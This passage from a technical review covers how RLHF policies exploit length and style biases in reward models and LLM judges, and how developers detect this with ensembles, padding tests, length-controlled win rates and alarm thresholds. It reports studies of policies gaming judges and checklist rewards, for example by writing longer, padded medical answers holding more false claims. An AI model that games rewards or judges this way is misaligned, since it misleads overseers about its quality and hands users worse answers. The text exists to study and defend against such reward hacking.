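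The proof assumes that each score is the sum of quality and error, and that nothing else restricts quality, so h can be any function. The errors needn't be normal, equally large or equally correlated. A developer who knows something about quality can rule out some choices of h. In a padding test, for example, the developer adds text that contributes nothing, and so knows that quality hasn't risen. The developer knows this from the test's design and couldn't have learned it from the reward models. Statistical models that separate quality from shared confounders also rely on assumptions of this kind about how the two behave.

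The alternative is an outside measure of quality, such as a checked answer or fresh human judgement. Developers often use a stronger reward model instead, but its errors distort the estimate. If they are independent of the ensemble's errors and have variance τ², they add τ² to the apparent error variance of the mean and leave disagreement unchanged, just as a shared error would. If the true error variance of the mean is 0.68 and τ² = 0.5, a developer would measure 1.18.

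A developer can solve this problem with two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. The developer calculates the ensemble's error against each measure, then takes the covariance of the two results, which averages out the independent noise. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance was 0.625. A single noisy measure gave estimates of up to 1.626, while the two-measure estimates stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

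Two language models are unlikely to make independent errors. If the outside model also overrates length, its error and the ensemble's cancel when their scores are compared, and the ensemble looks more accurate than it is.

### Tests with real reward models

In their first test with real models, Afrin and Shihab fitted σ² and ρ to the errors of two reward models on 120 prompts. The equal-variance formula predicted a disagreement of 0.147, and they measured 0.176, which is close enough to suggest that the formula is a reasonable approximation.

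A larger test used reward models from three families. Four of them (two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral) together had an effective size of 1.56 on answers from one small language model and 1.49 on answers from another. An effective size of 1.5 from four members implies an average error correlation of about 0.56. But the researchers measured errors against a single Llama-based reward model, whose mistakes count as errors shared by all four, so the true effective size may be higher.

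With 32 answers to choose from, using four reward models instead of one reduced how much they overstated the chosen answer's quality, from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. The quality lost by not choosing the best answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The test can't show whether mixing model families caused these improvements, because both two-model ensembles consisted of DeBERTa models.

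A script can check the final answer to a maths question, so no reward model is needed as the outside measure. On GSM8K, Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 combinations of five reward models. The full ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. Its scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers by a smaller amount. The benefit is probably real, but the model that wrote the answers was so weak that the result may not hold for better models.

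A good outside measure was harder to find for open-ended prompts, where length bias matters most. Two candidate reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths questions but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice between them could reverse a conclusion about the ensemble.

### Whether mixed families help

The formulas above support using diverse reward models. Any fall in error correlation reduces the error of the mean and raises disagreement, so the ensemble becomes more accurate and easier to monitor. Eisenstein and colleagues' win rates also support diversity, since they were highest for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. However, it is uncertain how much further correlation falls when the members come from different companies.

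In the evidence so far, using more language models as judges adds little independent information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the formula for effective size gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99 independent votes. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, less often than the best single judge at 95.5%.

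Kohli also measured correlations on a task in which judges decide whether one sentence follows from another. Pairs of judges from different families had an average error correlation of 0.389, only slightly below the 0.437 and 0.435 of the two same-family pairs. The three most correlated pairs all paired judges from different families. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Item difficulty, as measured by disagreement among human annotators, explained little of the shortfall.

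Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in multiple-choice answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. After controlling for accuracy, this rate was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across companies. A developer who replaces weak ensemble members with strong ones may therefore lose some of the variety in errors that an alarm depends on.

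Both studies measured whether judges choose the same wrong answer on fixed test items. Neither trained a policy, and a policy can find weaknesses in the judges that fixed items don't reveal. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* did train one, and replacing the single evaluator with an ensemble didn't prevent the late collapse in accuracy. The paper suggests that the policy found strategies that worked across evaluators.

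Judges from different model families differ in how far a policy can exploit them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small Qwen policy on maths questions against each of three judges, using the judge's assessment of whether the answer was correct as the reward. After 100 to 150 steps, all three judges accepted a larger share of wrong answers. The share rose from 16% to 47% for a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, from 28% to 76% for a Llama judge of similar size, and from 27% to 89% for an OLMo judge. Differences this large might have produced visible disagreement if all three had scored the same answers. Each policy trained against only one judge, however, so these figures don't show whether the other judges would accept the same wrong answers.

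An earlier result gives more reason to use diverse reward models, because responses designed to get undeserved high scores from one leading model rarely got them from another. Those responses contained oddities such as gibberish, which exploit the quirks of a particular model. A preference for longer answers or lists is less specific to one model. It can come from the labels, the pretraining text or what is easy to learn, so changing the model family removes only one possible cause.

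A developer who suspects a particular bias can include an ensemble member trained to avoid it. Suppose four members have a length slope of 0.010 and a fifth, trained on data balanced by length, has a slope of zero. For 200 extra tokens, the members' rewards rise by 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, which have an SD of 0.8, four times the spread in the earlier illustration. The balanced member must still be accurate, which is possible on some data but not all. After balancing, Singhal and colleagues' reward model was still 61.9% accurate on Stack, but close to guessing on WebGPT. Adding such a member also helps the ensemble detect only the bias that the developer identified in advance.

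## Telling a real improvement from an exploited bias

Outputs outside the annotated range may be better answers, so when a detector flags them, the developer still has to find out whether whatever raised the reward also improved the answers.

Lamparth and colleagues give a testable definition of a spurious feature. A feature is spurious if expected true quality doesn't depend on it among responses to the same prompt that match on every other feature on the developer's list. Longer responses usually contain more detail, so length may look relevant to quality until the developer adds detail to the list. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on which responses are compared. Length could improve answers of around 100 tokens but be spurious among answers of 1,000 tokens.

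The developer can hold length fixed and compare rewards, hold content fixed and change the length, or measure quality directly.

### Comparing answers of equal length

If training improved more than length, the trained policy's answers should earn more than the reference policy's answers of the same length. Singhal and colleagues turned this into a statistic, the non-length reward gain:

1. Sample answers from both policies on held-out prompts and score them with the reward model.
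2. Sort the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide.
3. In each bucket, subtract the reference policy's average reward from the trained policy's.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it from both policies.
5. Divide the result by the overall gain in reward.

A made-up example with two buckets shows the arithmetic:

| Length | Reference policy | Trained policy | Difference in reward |
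|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 60 answers, average reward 0.0 | 20 answers, average reward 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 120–139 tokens | 40 answers, average reward 1.0 | 80 answers, average reward 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All | 100 answers, average reward 0.40 | 100 answers, average reward 0.92 | 0.52 |

The non-length gain is (80 × 0.2 + 120 × 0.1) / 200 = 0.14, or 27% of the overall gain of 0.52. The other 0.38 comes from having more answers in the longer bucket. This split is exact if both policies supply the same number of answers and both appear in every bucket. In that case,

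overall gain = Σ w̄ × (r′ − r) + Σ (w′ − w) × r̄,

where the sums run over buckets, w and w′ are the shares of each policy's answers in a bucket, r and r′ are the average rewards there, and a bar marks the average of the two policies' values.

Singhal and colleagues reported these results for PPO:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
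| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a strong KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On Stack, the reference policy's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to earn reward by writing more. That may explain much of the high share there.

The WebGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on few comparable answers. The longest of eight samples from the WebGPT reference policy averaged 141 tokens, 41 more than the average sample. If lengths are roughly normal, this implies a standard deviation (SD) of about 29 tokens among answers to one prompt. The trained policy's average of 230 tokens is then about 4.5 SD above the reference policy's average. Answer length also varies between prompts, which adds a little overlap, but most length buckets still contain answers from only one policy, so they can't be used to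 compare the two. The answers that do share a bucket are the reference policy's longest and the trained policy's shortest, often written for different prompts.

By the same calculation, the trained policy's average for RLCD is less than 1 SD above the reference policy's, so 27.2% is the best supported of the three main figures. For WebGPT, the run with a strong KL penalty is more informative because its answers averaged only 120 tokens, but its share is still low, at 15.1%. A developer who uses this statistic should also report how many answers fall in buckets with, for example, at least 20 answers from each policy.

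A regression can replace the buckets. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) models the log-odds that a reward model prefers one text to another as

β₀ + β₁ × (difference in length),

so that β₀ gives the preference at equal length. On a test of utilitarian judgements, every model analysed preferred the longer text, and each extra token added 0.07 to 0.14 to the log-odds. For two otherwise equal texts, a lead of ten tokens would mean a 67% to 80% chance of winning. Yet the models' accuracy at equal length was within 3 percentage points of their raw accuracy. A strong preference for length can leave the overall result almost unchanged if the better text is about as often the shorter one. The regression needs overlap as much as the buckets do. If one policy's answers are all much longer, the preference at equal length is an extrapolation of the fitted line.

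Both methods show what raised the reward model's score, which isn't the same as what improved the answers. A gain at equal length could come from extra headings, and a gain that came through length could reflect better answers. Scoring the same length-matched answers with a gold measure would show whether the gain at equal length is a real improvement, but not whether the added length made answers better.

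### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with no reward model at all. The reward was

1 − |length / L − 1|,

which rises steadily up to a target length L and then falls. They set L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and kept the usual KL penalty. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's. Each cell gives the win rate, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

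| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length as the reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts per dataset, chance can move a win rate by about 4 points either way, so the first two rows don't differ detectably. Since a reward that ignored the content of every answer did as well, a 58% win rate against the starting policy is no evidence that the policy learned anything from the annotators' preferences beyond "write more".

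The last two rows of the table show that the judges didn't simply count words. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight samples produced longer answers than the length-trained policy, but they won less often. Removing the KL penalty made answers longer still on WebGPT and RLCD, and the win rates fell. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy could reach the target only by describing things more fully. Those answers may have been somewhat better, but the judges may also have favoured a descriptive style that tends to accompany length. The win rates can't distinguish between these explanations, and the paper warns that the judges may have a length bias.

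A length-only run can serve as a placebo. It needs no preference data, and judges can compare its answers directly with the ordinary policy's. If the ordinary policy doesn't win, its reward model has contributed nothing that these judges can detect.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

When OpenAI traced its creature words, it compared outputs for the same task. An edit controls for more, because both versions are the same answer in a different form. The developer makes a few hundred edited versions and rescores them:

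| Edit | If the reward follows content | If the reward follows form |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen a reference answer without adding information | Level or lower | Higher |
| Shorten the policy's answer but keep every claim | Level or higher | Lower |
| Turn the policy's list into paragraphs | About level | Lower |

The last row needs a human check, since a list can make instructions easier to follow and so deserve some extra reward.

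In this test the developer creates the missing long and short answers, so it doesn't depend on overlap as matching by length does. It also measures the size of the bias. Suppose training added 100 tokens to the average answer and 2.0 to the average reward. If padding the reference answers by 100 tokens raises their average reward by 1.5, length alone could explain three-quarters of the gain.

Developers usually ask a language model to edit answers because editing hundreds by hand is slow, but the model changes more than they asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by having a language model reverse the sentiment of dialogue responses and then reverse it back. The distribution of rewards after the second rewrite differed from the original, though it would have been the same if the model had changed only sentiment.

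Their remedy is to compare the first rewrite with the second and leave the original out. For a long answer y, the estimated effect of length is

R(y rewritten short, then long again) − R(y rewritten short).

Suppose a long answer with typos scores 2.0, its length adds 0.5, and the rewriting model always fixes typos, which adds 0.8. The short rewrite scores 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. Subtracting that from the original score gives 2.0 − 2.3 = −0.3, as if length lowered the reward. Rewriting the short version to be long again gives a score of 2.8, and 2.8 − 2.3 gives the correct length effect of 0.5. Fixing the typos doesn't affect this difference because both rewrites have clean spelling.

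Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the feature's effect. The first assumption may not hold for length. A model that shortens an answer may drop facts that it can't recover when it lengthens the result, though it may invent others. The developer can list the claims in the original and check that each one remains after both rewrites.

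A feature's effect on reward can also differ between responses that have it and responses that lack it. For a policy that has already left the annotated range, the more relevant measurement is how much reward its long answers lose when trimmed. Padding the reference policy's answers measures the incentive near the start of training, which may have been larger or smaller.

Trimming is harder to do cleanly than adding. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-5-mini rated the quality of language models' edits on a scale of 1 to 10. With a direct instruction, edits that added a feature averaged 9.4 and edits that removed one averaged 8.0. The paper's own method, which guides the rewriter with evidence, raised the average for removals to 9.3.

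The results for the Skywork family suggest that a reward model can pass a padding test and still encourage longer answers. A policy can lengthen an answer with plausible detail as well as with filler. If padding leaves the reward unchanged, the developer has ruled out only the crudest form of length bias and still needs to check whether any detail the policy adds is true and useful.

### Longer medical answers and their errors

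Accuracy is a natural measure for this because a competent checker can assess a factual claim however long the answer is. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, shows how accuracy can change as answers grow. Its policies were trained without a preference-trained reward model. Instead, each prompt had a rubric listing things a good answer should contain or avoid, and a language model marked each item as met or not. The reward was the weighted share of items met. The growth in length therefore can't come from a reward model extrapolating beyond the range of its annotated comparisons, but it is evidence of how longer answers can earn more reward while quality falls.

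The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using the more accurate of two checkers. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of "include this" items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while success on "avoid this" items slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three leading language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then rated the answers without seeing the checklists:

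| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

When given the checklists, the same three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without them they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Things an answer should include made up 90.2% of the checklists' weight, so a policy could gain a lot by covering more material and lose little by making mistakes.

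The factual correctness rating could have dropped even if the policy's error rate per claim stayed the same. The judges' instructions based the rating on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two errors, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and gets a 5, while an answer with 40 claims contains four errors and gets a 3.

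A separate analysis of individual claims supports the same conclusion. It covered 200 prompts at eight checkpoints and compared answers only with others to the same prompt, because answers to hard prompts contain more errors and meet fewer items. Answers that met more of the "include this" items tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false didn't change (−0.01). The trained policy probably made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

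Whether to judge harm by the number of errors or the error rate depends on the use. Any false statement can hurt someone who follows medical advice, so the number of errors matters there. The error rate is better for judging whether training damaged the policy's knowledge. A developer should record both, along with the number of correct claims that the longer answers added.

The content of the checklist also matters. On HealthBench, where people wrote the checklists and "avoid this" items carry 22.5% of the weight, the same policy's answers became two-thirds longer, but their overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

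### Judges with the same length bias

Language model judges produced most of the quality figures above. If a judge overrates length in the same way as the reward model, longer answers raise both scores. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the scorers share.

Comparing the two scores over a whole training run is more informative than comparing them once. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on checklists with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. Every 20 steps, the checker and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers to questions from outside the training data. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while the checker's kept climbing to 72%. The researchers argue that a judge's fixed bias would shift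 its scores by a constant amount, which can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

The argument works for a judge that is always too generous, but not for one with a length bias, because even a bias that is fixed per token adds up to more as answers get longer. Suppose true quality falls by 0.5 while answers grow by 200 tokens. A judge that overrates each token by 0.005 would record an improvement of 0.5, and one that underrates each token by the same amount would record a fall of 1.5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy.

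They therefore looked at the answers. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied items about structure but added little content. On science questions, every late answer hit the length limit. The checker also often credited items that the stronger judge rejected, while the reverse happened for at most 3.1% of items. This is better evidence of exploitation than the two curves alone, and reading the answers for a few minutes is enough to find much of it.

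### Length-controlled win rates

Another approach keeps the biased judge and subtracts the effect of length from its verdicts. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to its verdicts:

P(model preferred) = σ(quality + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + difficulty).

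Here Δ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how much length sways the judge in comparisons with that model. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. The tanh function levels off at 1, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the win rate expected if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

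The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game. Asking the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction reduced the effect of these instructions much more for some models than for others. The variation in Mixtral 8x7B's win rate fell from 10.9 points to 0.7, while Claude 2.1's fell only from 15.2 to 12.1. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very brief answer can leave out something useful.

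The correction has the same weakness as the buckets when a policy has drifted far in length. The regression estimates the effect of length from differences among one model's answers. If those answers are longer than the baseline's by about four standard deviations on average, nearly all of them have tanh values between 0.96 and 1. The length term is then almost the same for every answer, and the regression can't separate it from the quality term. Dubois and colleagues also added a mild penalty on φ to stop developers from gaming the correction by cutting off bad answers. This penalty makes the regression attribute an ambiguous advantage to quality first, so the correction is likely to be too small when every answer is far longer than the baseline's.

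The regression also adjusts only for length. A judge who likes headings or a confident tone will still reward them, and in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, penalising length pushed a policy toward overconfidence. The regression can also remove part of a real improvement. If a policy's answers win because they include three extra steps the user needs, it may treat some of that advantage as length bias. The corrected figure estimates which model would win at equal length, but a developer may care more about which answers are better at the lengths users will see.

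### New labels in the new range

People can judge the long answers directly, which provides the evidence that the original preference data lacked. On prompts not used in training, annotators choose between the trained policy's answer and the reference policy's. They need enough time to read both answers and a way to check the claims, because a hurried reader may take length as a sign of effort.

Human labels don't by themselves remove length bias. Dubois and colleagues note that people showed length and style biases similar to the automatic judge's in the data behind AlpacaEval, although the researchers expected models to be able to exploit the judge's biases more. The developer can measure the annotators' bias by mixing in control pairs that match a reference answer with the same answer padded to the trained policy's typical length.

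Suppose annotators choose the trained policy's answer 65% of the time and the padded control 60% of the time. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, these are leads of 0.62 and 0.41. The difference of 0.21 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, so padding alone would have produced most of the apparent improvement. If annotators had rejected the padded versions and still chosen the policy's answers 65% of the time, the case for a real improvement would be much stronger.

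The subtraction assumes that annotators respond to length in the policy's answers as they do in the controls. Obvious padding may annoy them, and the controls would then understate the bias. The padding should therefore read as naturally as the policy's prose. The comparison also needs more labels than estimating a single win rate. With 400 pairs of each kind, the lead of 0.21 would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and reaching 2 would take roughly 750 of each. The developer should have annotators judge answers to the more common types of prompt separately, since extra length may improve how-to guides but not summaries.

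## Setting alarm levels and acting on an alarm

Monitoring produces a number for every feature at every checkpoint, and some of those numbers will look unusual by chance. The developer has to decide in advance how unusual a number must be to trigger action, and what that action will be.

There appears to be no published standard for setting these alarm levels. Researchers choose their own, such as the 1% limit that Miao and colleagues apply to distances between hidden states, but none has set a level for outputs whose length or style falls outside the range of the preference data.

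### Counting outputs above the 99th percentile

Suppose a developer samples one output for each of 500 prompts. If the output lengths follow the same distribution as the preference data, about 5 should exceed the data's 99th percentile. The standard deviation of that count is √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.2, so a count of 8 is unremarkable. Chance alone would produce 12 or more about once in 200 checkpoints and 15 or more about once in 5,000, so a count of 15 is a clear sign that the lengths no longer follow that distribution.

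The calculation assumes the outputs are independent. If the developer instead draws five outputs for each of 100 prompts, a prompt that calls for a long answer can add several to the count. With a correlation of 0.5 between outputs for the same prompt, the SD rises to 3.8, and 15 is only 2.6 SD above the expected count.

The 99th percentile is also an estimate. If it comes from only 500 annotated responses, its uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the count from 2.2 to about 3.1. This hardly matters with tens of thousands of responses, but keeping a separate record for each type of prompt can easily leave only a few hundred responses in each.

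In very large samples, by contrast, even a small increase can set off an alarm. If 600 of 50,000 outputs are above the 99th percentile instead of the expected 500, the excess is 4.5 standard deviations, although the share has risen only from 1% to 1.2%. A sensible rule therefore also requires a minimum share, such as 3%.

### Hundreds of tests in one run

Tracking 30 features at 20 checkpoints means 600 tests. At the 1% level, about 6 of them will give false alarms even if nothing has changed, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.8%.

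The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the whole run below 5% requires a significance level of 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, for each test. For the count of long outputs, that raises the alarm level from 12 to 16. The correction is still valid when features are correlated, as length and headings often are, but it is then stricter than necessary.

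The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. With 30 features and a 5% limit, the developer sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05/30. Suppose the smallest four are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.02. Their limits are 0.0017, 0.0033, 0.0050 and 0.0067, so the first three features raise an alarm. Bonferroni would use 0.0017 for all of them and flag only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of features for a person to investigate, while Bonferroni suits an alarm that halts an expensive run.

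Another option is to require the same feature to exceed its level at two checkpoints in a row. If false alarms at successive checkpoints were independent, 30 features would produce an expected 30 × 19 × 0.01², or 0.06, false alarms per run. Independence is unlikely because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and the developer reuses the same prompts. If 30% of false alarms recur at the next checkpoint, the expected number is 1.7. The developer can remove much of this dependence by confirming each alarm on fresh prompts, while keeping the fixed prompts for tracking.

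Waiting for a second alarm can also delay the response until after a rapid change. In Park and colleagues' two-epoch dialogue run, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. Only the first of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would fall in that period, so a rule that required alarms at two checkpoints in a row would respond only after the increase. Early checkpoints should therefore be closer together.

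Detecting slow drift requires adding up counts across checkpoints. Eight long outputs out of 500 wouldn't raise an alarm at any one checkpoint, but eight at each of six checkpoints makes 48 out of 3,000. The number expected by chance is 30, with an SD of 5.4, so the excess is 3.3 SD. This evidence is weaker if the same few prompts account for the excess each time.

### Using repeated runs as a baseline

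Nearly every successful training run changes the outputs, so a statistical test against the preference data will often detect a harmless change. Earlier runs with the same settings but different random seeds show how much change is normal, provided someone has checked that their final policies were good.

Results can vary considerably between such runs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) repeated the standard PPO pipeline three times with a small Pythia model, each time with a new reference policy and new preference data. The win rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for another method.

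A handful of healthy runs is too few to set an alarm level with a low false alarm rate. After five healthy runs, a sixth has a one in six chance of producing the longest outputs. Ranking alone would need 99 healthy runs for a 1% false alarm rate. Assuming that the runs follow a normal distribution helps, but with only five runs the level has to be 4.1 SD above their average for the same rate, compared with 2.3 SD if the true average and SD were known. The baseline also applies only to the recipe that produced it, so a developer who changes the learning rate or reward model needs new healthy runs.

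### Reading the signals together

An alarm on one measure is rarely enough to identify the problem, so the table combines four measures: departure from the annotated range, the slope of proxy reward against length at the policy's median length, disagreement among reward models, and a gold measure such as checked answers or fresh human judgement.

| Outputs and the range | Slope of proxy reward | Disagreement | Gold measure | Likely reading | Next check |
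|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Steady | Steady | Rising | Training is working | Continue sampling |
| Outside at one checkpoint only | Steady | Steady | Not yet measured | Chance | Repeat with fresh prompts |
| Longer than the range | Positive | Steady | Rising | Better answers, or judges with the same length bias | Add padded control pairs and check facts |
| Longer than the range | Positive | Steady | Flat or falling | A length bias that the reward models share | Run the padding test on each model, then collect labels |
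| Outside | Any | Rising | Rising | Useful answers of an unfamiliar kind | Label a sample and repeat the gold measure sooner |
| Outside | Any | Rising | Falling | The reward models extrapolate differently and the policy exploits some of them | Read the responses with the widest spread |
| Bunched at the token limit | Unchanged below the limit | Any | Falling | Truncated answers | Raise the limit and sample again |
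| Inside on every feature | Steady | Steady | Falling | An unlisted habit, or a bias within the range | Rank words against the data and read outputs |

The gold measure is the most expensive, so it will often be missing when an alarm goes off. Without it, a policy that writes better long answers can look the same as one that exploits a shared length bias. It is therefore better to respond to a range alarm by collecting gold judgements than by ending the run automatically.

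### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If the gold measure has fallen, the developer can go back to the checkpoint where it was highest. That checkpoint may come early in training. When Rafailov and colleagues trained policies with DPO and two related methods under loose KL limits, most reached their best win rates within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse.

Stopping a run early can't produce a better policy than the best one the run has already reached. In one experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, with GPT-4o judging in place of humans, the PPO policy won 50.8% of comparisons with the starting model after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158. Going back to step 79 would have avoided the decline but left a policy that did barely better than the starting model. Another method in the same experiment won 57.5% at step 79 and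 61.5% at step 158, so PPO's poor result came from how it changed the policy as well as how long it ran.

The proxy reward is also an unreliable signal for when to stop. In the same paper, a method held the proxy reward near a limit chosen from earlier runs, but the gold reward kept changing.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints favours lucky measurements. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 3 points, the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate will appear about 5.6 points better than the average. The developer should measure the chosen checkpoint again with new judgements.

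### New labels and new weights

Labeling the policy's current outputs is the only response to an alarm that extends the annotated range. Because a reward model learns from differences within pairs, the new pairs should compare long answers with short ones and with trimmed versions that keep the same content. After retraining, the developer updates the annotated range but keeps the old record so that the total drift remains visible.

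A cheaper alternative is to reuse the existing labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that a reward model with limited capacity fits best where its training data are most common. As the policy changes, the most relevant pairs are those it would now be likely to write. The correction therefore multiplies each pair's training loss by

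w = [π(A) × π(B)] / [π_ref(A) × π_ref(B)],

where π is the current policy and π_ref the one that wrote the responses. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The annotator's preference doesn't enter the formula, because the correction assumes that people would choose the same response whichever policy had written the pair.

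The method retrains the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples. It also makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, since the retrained reward model should be more accurate near that policy. In summarisation with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. Both the labels and the win-rate judgements came from a Skywork reward model. When they came from GPT-4.1 Nano instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra training added about 19% to the running time.

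The evidence that the weights produced the improvement is weaker. In a single-seed comparison, PPO won 59.6%, PPO with only the moved KL reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, and the remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds. Raw weights also vary so widely that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in their language model experiments, which made them nearly equal. Even a pair that had become e⁵⁰ times as likely would get a weight of only about 1.05.

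Stronger weights would create a different problem by reducing the effective sample size. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5. The usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², gives an effective sample size of 39, so the reward model would learn about as reliably as from 39 equally weighted pairs. The paper's bound on the reward model's error also grows in proportion to the largest weight.

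For length drift, the main limitation is that reweighting adds no comparisons. If no annotated answer exceeds 300 tokens, the weights can emphasise those near 300, but no pair contains an answer of 1,000. Mathematically, the correction requires only that the original policy could have written every response that the current one writes. This always holds because a language model gives every response a nonzero probability, but a response that the original policy never wrote still has no label. The chatbot experiments limited answers to 106 tokens, so they provide little evidence about very long answers.

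A developer who uses this method should keep comparing outputs with the original preference data, because the logged KL divergence resets to zero each time the reference model is updated.

### Keeping the policy to supported responses

Behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which reached 61.5% in the comparison with PPO above, is designed to keep the policy where the reward model has training data. Its reward model has a second output trained to predict the next token in the preference data. During policy training, a token counts as unsupported if this output gives it a probability below 0.0001. The algorithm assigns a very low value (−15 in the experiments) to text containing an unsupported token, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. Supported tokens keep their ordinary value.

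In three PPO runs, the proxy reward model was less reliable on unsupported responses. It agreed with the gold model on 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported responses, compared with 72% to 76% of pairs with supported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

The researchers also compared response lengths. Responses grew towards the maximum length under both plain PPO and an ensemble of four reward models with a penalty on their variance. The four models differed only in their random seeds, so they may all have rewarded length, which would explain the ensemble's result. Using the lowest of the four scores gave shorter responses, as did an ordinary KL penalty. BSPO gave responses of intermediate length, although it does not explicitly control length.

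The method does not guarantee that result, because it checks one token at a time. Suppose that in the preference data, an answer that has reached 300 tokens continues at each further token with probability 0.9. Each of these probabilities is far above the 0.0001 limit, but the chance of 200 more tokens is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. A policy could therefore write a 500-token answer without using any unsupported tokens, so the developer still needs to track length separately.

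Confinement has two other drawbacks. It doesn't correct any length bias within the annotated range, and it discourages good answers of kinds missing from the data. If the tests of real improvement show that longer answers are better, collecting new labels is more suitable than confinement.

### Penalising length

When length is the only problem, the developer can penalise it directly. Park and colleagues subtract α from the reward for every token. In DPO this changes the loss for a pair to

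−log σ(m + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected)),

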